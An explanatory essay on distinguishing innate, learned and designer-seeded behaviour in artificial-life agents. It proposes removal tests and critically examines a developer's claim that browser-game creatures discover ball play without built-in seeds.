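# Removal Tests for Learned and Innate Behaviour in Artificial-Life Agents

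## Learned, innate and seeded behaviour in simulated agents

Artificial life is a field of research and engineering that tries to produce lifelike behaviour in software. It usually studies simulated creatures, or agents, that live in a simulated world, look for food, avoid harm and, in many systems, breed. An early commercial example was the home-computer game *Creatures*, whose virtual pets had simulated brains, body chemistry and genes. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) described the game's technology in a paper also called *Creatures*. They had occasionally seen the pets do things that looked social, such as cooperating in play with a ball or chasing one another in apparent unrequited love. But they found it very difficult to establish how much of this was genuine and how much came from anthropomorphism, the observer's tendency to see human feelings and intentions in things that may have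 neither.

That tendency is strong even in people who know how the software works. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Nine hours to live in Eden* had read a technical paper on the game, but still talked to the screen and felt responsible for a newly hatched pet. Researchers are still asking the question. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), they put an agent called Eko on a simulated island without giving it a task, and it explored, built things and made up games. They found several of the classical signatures of play in this behaviour, but their title leaves open whether it was play.

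Even when everyone agrees that a behaviour is real, its origin may be in doubt. A creature that reliably hits balls may have learned to, inherited the habit from ancestors that evolved it, or been programmed with it. These cases look the same on screen. Telling them apart requires knowing what went into the agent before it had any experience, which takes some knowledge of how people build such agents.

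### The parts of an agent

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defines an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated system that receives inputs from an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An artificial-life agent fits this definition. Its body may be no more than a position on a grid and a store of energy. Its senses turn parts of the surroundings into numbers, and its controller turns those numbers into an action. Many agents also have drives, which are internal variables such as hunger or boredom, and the agent is rewarded when a drive is reduced. The world has its own rules for what happens when an agent eats or pushes something.

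*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) describes very simple agents that live on a grid, spend energy on existing, thinking and acting, regain it by eating grass, and die when it reaches zero. At each time step, the controller takes in eleven numbers and outputs one of five actions. The pets in Creatures are much more elaborate, with rough versions of sight, hearing and touch. When an object comes into a creature's line of sight, a single unit in its brain that stands for that kind of object switches on. Small programs in the toys and food control how they react to a creature, so some of what looks like the creature's behaviour may come from the objects' programs.

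### Three sources of behaviour

Many controllers in this field are neural networks, which are webs of simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. Suppose one unit switches on at the sight of food and another triggers eating. If the weight between them is zero, the sight of food has no effect on eating. A large positive weight makes the agent eat whenever it sees food, and a negative weight suppresses eating. Each grid agent has 300 adjustable weights, which together determine what it does in any situation it can perceive. Explaining where a behaviour came from therefore largely means explaining what set the weights.

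A designer can set some behaviours by hand. *How a Creature Learns to Play With a Ball*, an account by the developer of a browser-based artificial-life game, describes newborns whose wiring already links hunger to eating, tiredness to sleep and danger to flight. The developer built in these links because he or she thought them too important to leave to chance. Designers also shape behaviour indirectly, by deciding which actions exist, what the agents can sense and what counts as reward.

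Simulated evolution sets the weights without anyone choosing their values. Each agent has a genome, a string of numbers from which the program builds the newborn. Agents that survive long enough to reproduce pass on copies of their genomes with small random changes, often after mixing the genomes of two parents. Over the generations, genomes that build successful agents become common. In the grid world, the genome specifies the 300 starting weights. The Creatures genome has about 320 genes, most of which describe structures, such as a chemical receptor or a region of the brain, rather than traits like fearlessness. Someone who found no ball-play gene in that genome would learn little, because many genes together could still produce a tendency to play.

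Learning changes the agent after birth. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a reward signal, a number that rates the outcome, and then adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, use a version simple enough to follow by hand. Each of their creatures keeps a table with an estimated value for each of three actions (resting, harvesting and dividing) in each of 128 situations. It usually picks the action with the highest value, and one time in twenty it picks at random. Afterwards it corrects the estimate:

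new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

The reward is mostly the energy gained or lost. A full harvest brings in 0.5 units and uses 0.08, for a reward of 0.42. If a creature's value for harvesting starts at zero, it rises to 0.084 after one such harvest and to about 0.151 after the next, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to the reward each time. Resting only uses energy, so its value falls below zero and the creature comes to prefer harvesting. Wu and colleagues did not write that preference into the table, but they did choose to reward energy gains.

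Actual systems mix these sources. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), evolution shapes the network's layout while reinforcement learning adjusts its weights during each lifetime. Wu and colleagues let a parent pass part of what it has learned to its offspring, so a preference the parent learned is present in its child at birth. Learning can also happen without changing the weights, as in Eko, which wrote its discoveries to text files and later reused them.

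### The dispute over the word "innate"

Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about instincts since Darwin without agreeing on what "innate" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) cites the biologist Patrick Bateson, who counted at least six meanings, including "present at birth", "not learned" and "shared by all members of a species". Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions, of which only eight had no obvious fault.

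Presence at birth is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is innate. Puberty is unlearned but comes years after birth, and some very early behaviour, such as a young bird's imprinting on its parent, depends heavily on experience. "Unlearned" is too broad, since it also covers cuts and scratches, an example given in *Innateness*. "Genetically specified" is inaccurate because genes specify at most the order of amino acids in a protein. Every trait also needs an environment, and nobody can say how much of a six-foot person's height came from genes.

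The remaining idea is developmental robustness, which holds that an innate trait develops in the same way across a range of environments. The difficulty is choosing the range. Nearly everyone, nearly everywhere, learns that water quenches thirst, so a learned belief can also be robust. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends fairly little on hearing other males but a good deal on courtship with females, so whether it looks robust depends on which of these the researcher varies.

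The best argument for giving up the word "innate" is that people who establish one of these properties tend to assume the rest, even though the properties don't always occur together. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* calls the inference from "this is an adaptation" to "this does not depend on learning" highly unreliable. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made a related criticism of Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Lorenz counted development in isolated animals as one mark of innate behaviour. Lehrman replied that an isolation experiment shows only that the animal did not need whatever the experimenter withheld. If a researcher reports exactly which changes in upbringing leave a behaviour unaffected, calling the behaviour "innate" adds no information and invites several wrong inferences.

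The best argument for keeping the distinction is practical. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, call a trait innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do. They measure the inside contribution by a comparison:

T(I, E) − T(I′, E)

Here T is the trait, I the organism's actual starting make-up, I′ some alternative make-up, and E the environment, which stays the same. The answer depends on which alternative one picks, and they accept this. A cowbird's starting make-up makes the difference between singing its own species' song and another's, while its environment makes the difference between singing one regional dialect and another. According to *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, Piccinini's short summary of the account, the distinction is useful because it shows where and when to intervene to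 change a trait. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* adds that Lehrman's complaint about neglected development applies only to questions about development. A researcher who wants to know how a grown animal's nervous system produces an action can still use the idea of instinct to frame and test hypotheses.

Lehrman's side seems right about the word "innate" as people ordinarily use it. Northcott and Piccinini escape the objection mainly because they replace the word with a comparison that researchers have to spell out. That comparison is much easier to make in a simulation than in an animal, since nobody can raise the same bird twice with a different starting make-up.

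### A working definition for simulations

An experimenter can read the whole initial state of a simulated agent, edit it and run the life again. Wu and colleagues did something similar with whole populations, using two copies of a population that shared an identical history up to a certain birth. From then on, newborns in one copy kept their inherited preferences. In the other, the researchers replaced each newborn's three action values in every situation with their average, so that it began life with no preference for any action. The population came to occupy at least 95 per cent of its world, over five successive samples, in all twenty runs with the preferences intact and in six runs without them. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026), which evolves programs rather than creatures, uses a similar idea to measure what lifetime learning contributes, by comparing performance before and after learning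 in every generation.

The terms "innate", "learned" and "instinct" are disputed, so this section uses them more narrowly. Innate behaviour is behaviour that an agent shows without the lifetime experience that could have taught it, whether evolution or a designer supplied it. It need not be present at birth, since some genes in Creatures can switch on as late as puberty. Learned behaviour depends on changes that experience makes in the agent during its lifetime. An instinct is a specific built-in link from a situation or drive to an action, such as "hungry, so eat".

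A seed, or candidate seed, is anything present before the agent's own experience that might produce the behaviour or steer the agent towards it. Every instinct is a candidate seed for the action it triggers, but so is a built-in attraction to unfamiliar objects, which names no action at all. (Programmers also call the start value of a random generator a seed; the full term, random-number seed, keeps the two apart.)

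A researcher can read all 300 weights of an evolved genome to the last digit and still not be able to tell by looking how the agent will behave, which is a good reason to run an experiment.

### The removal test

Innate and learned behaviour are two ends of a range. Eating in Creatures falls between them, because creatures learn when to eat through an inherited hunger drive. The level of a chemical represents the strength of this drive. When a hungry creature eats, the food lowers the drive and the creature's chemistry releases a reward, which strengthens the connections behind the choice to eat. A full creature has no hunger to lower, so eating doesn't produce this reward. Grand and colleagues report that creatures learn in this way to eat when hungry but not when full.

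Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that any animal that learns to behave adaptively must have some innate way of evaluating its actions. Learning requires an evaluation of how well an action turned out. If the animal learned that evaluation too, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and so on without end unless at least one was innate. In some of their simulated worlds, populations of learners also acquired a growing amount of useful innate behaviour over the generations.

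Removing everything unlearned would leave no learner, so a removal test targets only the seeds that might be producing one particular behaviour. The experimenter lists those seeds, takes them out, raises the agent again from birth and checks whether the behaviour still appears. The developer argues in *How a Creature Learns to Play With a Ball* that if a hidden instinct were producing the behaviour, removing it would stop the behaviour. If the behaviour still appears, the agent did not need the missing seeds, and its own experience is the likelier source, provided that the list was complete. General equipment for learning, such as the drives and the reward signal, normally has to stay in, so the test can show that an agent found a behaviour without a specific push towards it, but not that the agent started from nothing.

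## A worked example: creatures that discover ball play without an instinct for it

The developer who made that argument backed it with a test in a browser-based remake of *Creatures*. In June 2026 the developer reported removing the seeds for one behaviour, hitting a ball, and finding that most newborns still came to do it. *How a Creature Learns to Play With a Ball* is a blog post, not a published experiment. It describes the mechanism carefully and gives a handful of percentages, but not the data behind them.

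The background comes from a post from the month before, *I Asked Claude to Rebuild a 1996 Game. It Didn't Stop There*. The developer has been a software engineer for 17 years but admits to knowing neither machine learning nor biology. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the creatures' brains, chemistry and genetics under the developer's direction. By May each creature had 16 brain regions, 79 chemicals and 305 genes. Removing every seed from such a creature would first require finding them all in the code Claude wrote.

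### From first sight to habit

A newborn in this game can already strike. It also has a connection from the sight of a toy to the strike action, but the weight of that connection is practically zero. The developer claims that the creature's own experience raises this weight. Since the creature can't learn from a strike it has never made, something else has to cause the first one.

The process begins with two kinds of curiosity. The creature keeps a familiarity score for each kind of object, and objects with low scores attract it. A new ball has the lowest possible score, and the attraction fades as the creature sees the ball more often. The creature is also curious about outcomes. Before each action, one region of its brain predicts how its drives will change, and afterwards compares the prediction with the actual change. A large error raises a novelty signal, which keeps the creature exploring.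 A young creature may therefore keep hitting a familiar ball for as long as it predicts the results badly.

Every action the creature has barely tried also gets a small bonus on top of its learned value. The bonus shrinks with each use until it is negligible. The formula is the same for all actions, so it favours striking only while striking is new. According to the developer, the bonus replaces a hardwired "always try this" seed.

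The creature then picks an action by a weighted lottery known as softmax selection:

probability of an action = e^(its value / T) ÷ the sum of e^(value / T) over all actions

Here e is about 2.718, and T, the temperature, sets how random the creature's choices are. If one action has a value one point higher than another, the creature is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it when the temperature is 1, and about 55 times as likely when the temperature is 0.25. The game calculates the temperature from the creature's current state, starting from a baseline and adding to it for youth and novelty, up to a cap that stops randomness from overriding real hunger. A young creature is therefore most likely to try something it has no learned reason to do when it is beside a new ball. In the 1996 game, as Grand and colleagues describe it, the brain had 16 cells for 16 possible actions, and the creature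 did whatever the most active cell stood for, with no random choice.

Suppose the lottery selects a strike. The creature walks up to the ball, waits until it is at foot height and swings. The program checks what the swing has hit only at the moment of contact. Hitting a ball sends it flying and brings a reward, and ringing a bell is rewarded too. Hitting a fruit plant brings no reward. Neither does hitting another creature, which hurts it, because the developer thought that rewarding this would breed bullies.

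The size of the reward for hitting a ball depends on the creature's state:

reward = quality of the hit × boredom

If hit quality and boredom both run from 0 to 1, a hit of quality 0.8 earns 0.72 for a creature whose boredom is 0.9, but only 0.08 for one whose boredom is 0.1. The idea goes back to the original game, where eating rewarded a creature only if it was hungry. The developer adds that a hungry creature gets no reward for a hit. The formula has no term for hunger, so either another rule cancels the reward or hungry creatures in this game don't get bored, but it's unclear from the post which.

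Each connection that has just been active carries a temporary tag, called an eligibility trace, which fades over time. A reward strengthens each connection in proportion to what remains of its tag. The game calculates the reward at contact, before the ball bounces away, so the tags for seeing the toy and choosing to strike are still fresh, and the link between them grows, up to a limit. If an action runs for a few ticks of the game's clock (ten per second) without changing any drive, a mild negative signal weakens the connections behind it. A creature can therefore learn to leave fruit plants alone without a rule against hitting them.

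At first, the stronger link exists only in a fast memory that lasts through the day. During sleep the brain replays recent experiences, the good ones about three times as often as the rest, and copies what it learned from them into a slower, more durable memory. Grand and colleagues gave their creatures two weights per connection for a similar reason. The short-term weight changed sharply with each reward or punishment, and the long-term weight followed it as a kind of moving average, but the two drifted towards each other continuously, not only during sleep.

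The habit can also fade. As play relieves boredom, each further hit brings less reward, and without reward the link decays. The ball also becomes familiar, so curiosity no longer draws the creature back to it. A creature tested alone plays for a while and then walks away. In a colony, boredom keeps returning, so creatures play on and off.

### How much the figures support

The developer reports that after the removal of "every possible seed", around 88 to 91 per cent of first-generation creatures still discovered ball play, and that every colony discovered it. First-generation creatures are a sensible choice, since they have no parents from whom they could have inherited a habit. But the developer also mentions that the brain contains machinery for social imitation. The developer says the creatures find ball play "on their own", but it is unclear whether each one lived alone or whether some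 could have copied another. The colony figure adds little, because one successful member might be enough for a whole colony to count.

The developer also put food and a ball within reach of a hungry creature, which ate 98.9 per cent of the time and never struck the ball. Only creatures that were bored and not hungry struck it. Over a creature's life, the learnable link from toy to strike rose from zero to a peak, then fell by about 94 per cent once play had satisfied the creature's boredom.

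The choice between food and ball is poor evidence of learning, even though it looks like good judgement. Hunger already drives newborns to eat, so a hungry creature that had never touched a ball would presumably eat too. To show that learning affected the choice, the developer would have to compare creatures that had learned to play with creatures that hadn't.

The rise and fall of the link is much better evidence of learning. There is no reason for a fixed instinct to start at zero, grow with rewarded strikes and shrink when the rewards stop. If the measurement is right, something in these creatures changes with experience. Other parts of the brain could still have been mainly responsible for the strikes. Holding the link at zero for a whole life and counting the remaining strikes would test this, but the developer doesn't report trying it.

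### The seeds that stayed in

A residual seed is one the experimenter failed to list or chose to leave in place. The developer describes at least three features of this game that favour hitting balls, and nothing in the post indicates that the test removed any of them.

One is a permanent connection from boredom to striking. The developer mentions it but dismisses it as "fixed plumbing", a tiny constant that can neither grow nor fade. The developer is right that it isn't the learned habit, since that link rose from zero and fell by 94 per cent. But the connection could still help the habit get started. It makes a bored creature slightly more likely to strike than to do something else, and striking a ball is most rewarding when the creature is bored. After a few lucky hits, learning can take over. A weak push at the right moment may therefore matter a good deal, and describing the connection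 as "tiny" doesn't establish how much it helps.

Fans of the original game, *Creatures*, know this kind of seed well. *genetics discussion wood norns* (2011), written by a player, compares the standard genome for norns, the game's pets, with that of a breed made by another player. The breed has two extra instinct genes. One gives a reward of 129 for pushing things when bored and the other a reward of 156 for pulling them, while the instinct to eat food when hungry has a reward of 255. Neither gene is specific to toys, but a player who saw these norns pushing balls about would have good reason to suspect that the genes were responsible. The connection in the browser game also links a drive to an action, but it nudges the creature directly rather than through reward.

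A more serious problem is the rule that connects curiosity to action. The developer insists that curiosity draws a creature to investigate an unfamiliar object without specifying an action. But when the object is a ball, investigating means hitting it. The developer argues that a ball is by definition a thing to hit, which may be true in this game but isn't true of balls in general. An infant with a new ball may just as well roll, lick or drop it. With this rule, general curiosity about new things leads a creature straight to hitting the ball, the action whose origin is in question.

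The developer replies that curiosity can make a creature hit a ball once but doesn't affect whether hitting is worthwhile, and that a creature that got nothing for its first few strikes would stop. That seems correct, and it is why the example isn't simply a disguised instinct. But the 88 to 91 per cent is hard to interpret, because the developer doesn't define "discover". If a creature counted as a discoverer once it had hit a ball, the figure mostly measures how well the built-in rule works. It is a much better measure of learning if the creature had to keep coming back to the ball, or if its learned link had to reach some minimum strength.

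The third ingredient is the world itself. The designer decided that balls and bells would relieve boredom and that fruit plants and other creatures would not. The creature learns by experience which objects relieve boredom, but it can only discover effects the designer put there, and the developer chose the effect of other creatures with the resulting behaviour in mind. This weakens the case that ball play is learned less than the rule about investigating does. People also design real toys to be fun, and nobody concludes that a child's love of rattles is inborn. The test also has to keep the reward for hitting balls, because without it the creatures would have nothing to learn. But since that reward was built in, the creatures discovered an existing game rather than inventing one.

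The creature learned that striking is worth doing when a toy is in sight but not worth doing to a plant. It also learned part of the timing, although much of that comes from the rule that multiplies the reward by boredom. The strike was built in, including the wait for the ball to reach foot height, and so were the attraction to new objects and the rule that turned this attraction into a first attempt. On this evidence, it is plausible that no fixed instinct keeps these creatures playing, but not that they discovered ball play after every possible seed had been removed, at least in the ordinary sense of "every".

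### Missing details

Some of these doubts would be smaller if the developer had reported how many creatures were tested and why the result is a range. If 22 out of 25 creatures discovered ball play, the observed rate would be 88 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 70 and 96 per cent. With 880 out of 1,000, it could plausibly lie between about 86 and 90 per cent. The reported range could come from separate batches of creatures, different versions of the game or two ways of counting.

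There is also no figure for creatures that kept their seeds. If 90 per cent of them discover ball play too, the seeds made little difference. If all of them discover it, and in half the time, the seeds matter even though the behaviour survives without them. Players of the older games have made informal comparisons like this. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* (2025), a fan's account, describes norns that other players bred without instincts. These norns could still learn, but they were very inefficient without human help, especially when using lifts. Another norn, Socrates, couldn't learn and relied on instinct and the player's guidance. These are also anecdotes, but they show a drawback of removal that a success rate alone would hide.

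The rate at which creatures would discover ball play by chance is also missing. Softmax selection gives every action some probability, so even a creature that learned nothing would sometimes hit a ball. If it had 100 opportunities in its life and a 2 per cent chance of hitting the ball each time, the probability of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the true chance rate may be far lower. But without that rate, a figure of 88 to 91 per cent could reflect a lot of learning or almost none.

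*Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018) includes a similar comparison. Its agents explore a simulated room out of curiosity, and the researchers looked for structured behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as attending to objects, acting on them and making them collide. One comparison agent trained its internal model of the world in the same way but chose its actions at random. This is an ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what changes. The researchers used it mainly to measure how much active choice improved the agent's model of the world. In the browser game, a creature that picks its actions at random would instead show how many "discoveries" need no learning.

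The most important omission is a list of what the developer removed. It isn't clear whether any of the newborns' survival instincts counted as a seed for ball play. The boredom link clearly should have counted, and if the developer switched it off for the test, the result is considerably stronger than it now appears. A proper report would be fairly easy to produce. In May the developer described the simulation as deterministic, meaning the same starting state always leads to the same life, so anyone with the code and the starting states could repeat the test exactly.

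### The case of food sharing

In the June post, the developer claims only that the creatures learn to play with toys. The developer says food sharing, by contrast, depends on "an inherited instinct", but had explained it quite differently a month earlier.

According to the May post, Claude built a mechanism called mirror chemistry. When a creature perceives a nearby creature that is hungry or in pain, the game injects chemicals into the observer that raise its own discomfort. The observer can share, which transfers some of its glucose to the other creature. The other creature becomes less hungry, so the injections stop and the observer's discomfort falls. The observer also receives a small dose of endorphin as a reward. On this account, creatures discover through ordinary reinforcement learning that sharing makes them feel better.

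It is unclear from the two posts whether the code changed between them or only the description. The account of eating also shifted towards instinct. In May, newborns had faint instincts that helped them recognise food but had to learn that eating relieves hunger, whereas in June hunger drives eating from birth. The developer may have strengthened both instincts because too many creatures were starving, or may have described the code more cautiously after a closer look. Both accounts of food sharing could also fit the same code. The mirror chemistry is inborn, so someone who considered it decisive might reasonably call food sharing an instinct, even if each creature still had to learn what the share action does.

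A published experiment shows how much can depend on an ingredient like this. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a minimal version of a situation that biologists had studied in capuchin monkeys. One agent has access to food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 10 per cent at every step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food earns reward by reducing its drive, which is large when its energy is low. In some versions the partner's drive also counts, at half weight:

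D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

With the values Yoshida and Man chose, going from low to high energy reduces an agent's own drive by about 2.94. If the partner's drive is on the same scale, feeding a hungry partner reduces the combined drive by about 1.47, so the agent gains half as much from its partner's meal as from its own. Yoshida and Man compared four versions and ran each 20 times.

| Can the agent observe its partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive count towards its own? | What the agent learned |
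|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | It passed food often, since it couldn't tell when its partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | It passed food mainly when its partner was low |

Knowing that the partner was hungry made no difference unless the partner's hunger also counted as the agent's own. The same pattern held in two more elaborate worlds where agents could move about. Yoshida and Man explain that more training wouldn't have helped in the simple version, because an agent that cares only about its own energy always does best by eating. Every time it passes food, it risks a drop in energy that eating would have prevented. The agents did learn to share, since nobody wrote a rule telling them to pass food, but only because someone had already made their partner's hunger count as their own.

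Mirror chemistry has the same structure. If the May description is accurate, a removal test on food sharing would have to take out the chemistry, any direct instinct to share, and the endorphin reward that comes from the act of sharing itself. Sharing would then very probably disappear. But ball play would probably disappear too without the built-in link between contact with a ball and relief from boredom. In June the developer called ball play seedless and food sharing an instinct. As the two posts describe them, both behaviours combine a ready-made action with a built-in reward, and the creature learns to connect the two.

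## Listing the candidate seeds

Because the developer of the ball-playing creatures published no list of the seeds removed, nobody else can tell what the test rules out.

Researchers who simulate populations face a similar problem. Many describe their models with a checklist called the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). One of its questions, as UNIGIS Salzburg's *Lesson 12 Reporting a model* presents it, is which results follow so tightly from the model's rules that they are "built in" rather than emergent. This is the right question, but it offers little guidance on where to look for such results.

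Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a starting point. He treats what a system can do as the product of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for the algorithms a system starts with, r for the formats in which it represents things, k for its starting knowledge and e for its experience. In a true blank slate, k and r would be zero and a would be very small. The AI company DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go, as starting from a blank slate because it learned without records of human games. Marcus examined the design and found that it already included the rules, the structure of the board, a method for searching through moves and replies, network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs, and a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry. The programmers left this last procedure out of the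 chess version because chess doesn't stay the same when the board is rotated, so what each version started with depended partly on their knowledge of the two games.

Marcus adds that a and r can never be zero, because every learning system has to generalise from its experience in some particular way. An inventory therefore can't arrive at an agent with nothing built in, but it can sort the ingredients by what they contribute to one behaviour. Some specify the behaviour directly, as a built-in link from boredom to striking does. Others make it more likely without specifying it, as a small room containing only a ball would. Others are general conditions, such as the rule by which rewards change weights, which favour no particular behaviour but are necessary for the agent to learn.

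### Weights and wiring

The newborn's weights are the obvious first candidates. A seed for ball play could be a positive weight between the unit for seeing a toy and the unit for striking, or a chain of weights with the same effect. In a small brain with labelled units, the experimenter can look up the connection. In a larger network, it is more practical to run the newborn with its learning switched off and watch what it does. The experimenter can then remove the seed by setting the weights to zero or drawing new ones at random.

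Even random weights can contain useful structure. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search that scores each connection in a random network and keeps only the best ones, without changing any weights. The remaining network can perform well, though much of that performance comes from the search rather than from any skill already in the random network. Still, some random draws may lie closer to the behaviour than others, so an experimenter should raise agents from many draws.

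Fixed wiring is harder to remove, because it stays in place when the weights change. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for network layouts that work without training. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried several values, and bred new layouts from the ones that did well across all the values. One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. With one random weight shared by all connections, the best layout they found scored 515 on average, and a conventional network scored 7. After the individual weights were trained, the best layout scored 932 and the conventional network scored 918. Someone who tested only the trained networks would hardly notice that one of them had earned more than half its score before its individual weights were trained.

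An experimenter can expose a seed in the network's layout by giving all connections one shared random weight and checking whether the agent still performs the behaviour. Giving each connection its own random weight may hide the seed. Gaier and Ha's layout scored only 57 under that condition, because it depends on the weights having consistent signs. A newborn agent with such weights would seem unable to perform the behaviour, even though its layout might still make the behaviour easy to learn. To remove the seed, the experimenter has to substitute a generic layout and delete any links that learning can't alter.

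### Rewards, drives and curiosity

A reward for hitting balls specifies ball play as directly as an instinct does. To find such reward terms, the experimenter searches the code for every line that raises or lowers the reward. Deleting the term may leave the agent with nothing to learn, so the experimenter can instead give the same reward for rolling or pushing the ball as for hitting it.

Automating the reward doesn't necessarily remove the seed. In *Habitats* (2026), a population of reward programs evolves alongside the agents that train on them. But one component writes directives in ordinary language that describe the intended change in behaviour, and another turns them into new reward programs. The seed may therefore have moved from the reward to the directives. Agents built on language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their prompts and training text may also contain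 seeds.

Drives need a separate entry, because they determine when a reward is worth having. For each drive, the experimenter lists everything that lowers it. If hitting a ball is the only thing in the world that lowers boredom, boredom is practically a drive to hit balls. Adding other ways to lower boredom makes the drive less specific, and holding boredom constant removes its influence on when the creature plays.

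Curiosity can teach agents specific behaviours, although it looks harmless by comparison because it isn't aimed at any one of them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for outcomes they had failed to predict, not for the game's score. One version still outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks that is harder to predict, so the agent kept hitting bricks and collected points as a by-product. In a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones.

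Judging an exploration bonus requires working out which behaviour would earn most of it in this world. Replacing the bonus with a fixed rate of random actions removes the bias towards that behaviour but keeps some exploration.

### Actions, senses and the body

The list of available actions can contain most of a behaviour. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated world called Fruit Market, where agents learn to harvest, trade and eat fruit. Apple farmers harvest apples easily and bananas rarely, but they get more reward from eating bananas. The reverse is true for banana farmers. The agents soon learned to trade by choosing among 18 ready-made offers, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the program swapped the fruit.

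The researchers also tried replacing the offers with simpler actions that let an agent drop a fruit or give one to the nearest agent. Two agents could still have traded by each giving the other a fruit, but the agents almost immediately stopped using these actions.

To find seeds of this kind, the experimenter goes through the actions and counts how many steps of the behaviour each one combines. The experimenter removes these seeds by splitting the actions up, but the agent may then fail only because the task has become too hard. Johanson and colleagues believe that groups of people would learn to trade by dropping and giving.

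Seeds may also lie in ready-made perceptual categories. The creatures in *How a Creature Learns to Play With a Ball* have special senses that detect how far away a toy is and whether it is moving. A "toy" unit groups objects together before the creature has touched any of them, so what it learns about one toy can carry over to the rest. An experimenter can find such seeds by looking for inputs that represent an object's use rather than its appearance. Replacing these inputs with colours and shapes, or with raw pixels, removes the grouping. Marcus considers DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, partly because it started with little more than the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves.

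The body is an easy seed to overlook because it doesn't look like knowledge. A foot that naturally swings at ball height makes some discoveries much more likely than others. The body is also a source of structure in studies of newborn chicks. Sending the body random commands shows what it tends to do by itself, and changing its shape or the position of its sensors can remove that tendency.

### The world, the schedule and other agents

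Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity did so well in the video games they tested because game designers are good at guiding players through a task. The layout of a world can therefore be a seed, and so can its penalties. In Fruit Market, each step normally reduced an agent's reward by 0.25, and when Johanson and colleagues raised this penalty to 1, trade largely disappeared. If an agent that acts at random often stumbles into the behaviour, the world probably makes that behaviour easy to find. The experimenter can then rearrange the world or add other objects that might draw the agent's attention away.

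The training schedule covers what the agent meets and when, how long it trains, and what happens when it dies. Burda and colleagues found a seed in how training handles death. Many training programs signal to the learner that an episode, such as one game, has ended, which can leak information about the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive will reach a high score, since staying alive requires hitting the ball. When the researchers removed the signal, their agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict everything. Writing out a timeline of one agent's life helps find such seeds. Removing them may mean hiding a signal, as here, or shuffling the order of events.

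An agent may learn a behaviour from others that already know it. According to Alan Zucconi's *The AI of Creatures* (2020), Norns learned from experience, from each other and from the player. A log of what each agent saw before its first attempt would reveal possible demonstrations. Raising the agent alone, or among companions that never perform the behaviour, removes these demonstrations. But a partner can help without demonstrating anything. Fruit Market agents consistently learned to trade, even when each step reduced their reward by a full unit, if the world contained a marketplace that stayed in one place and always made the same offer.

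### Rewards for something else: the Avida experiment

Even rewards that have nothing to do with the behaviour belong on the list, as a well-known experiment in simulated evolution shows.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a platform for evolving small computer programs that copy themselves. The programs mutate through copying errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a handwritten ancestor. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing, and it couldn't perform any logic function.

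The researchers wanted to know how a complex function called EQU, short for "equals", could evolve. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. Avida's instruction set had only one logical operation, nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, coordinated by other instructions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

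Performing EQU multiplied a program's rate of energy gain by 32. Eight simpler functions earned smaller multipliers, from 2 to 16. The researchers then varied which of the simpler functions earned a multiplier and kept all other conditions the same.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
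| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

In the last group, the researchers removed every reward except the one for EQU, and EQU never evolved. These populations tried about 21.5 million genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the fully rewarded ones, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the failure.

The simpler functions mattered because they supplied parts for EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Without rewards for those functions, selection didn't preserve the parts long enough for EQU to evolve from them.

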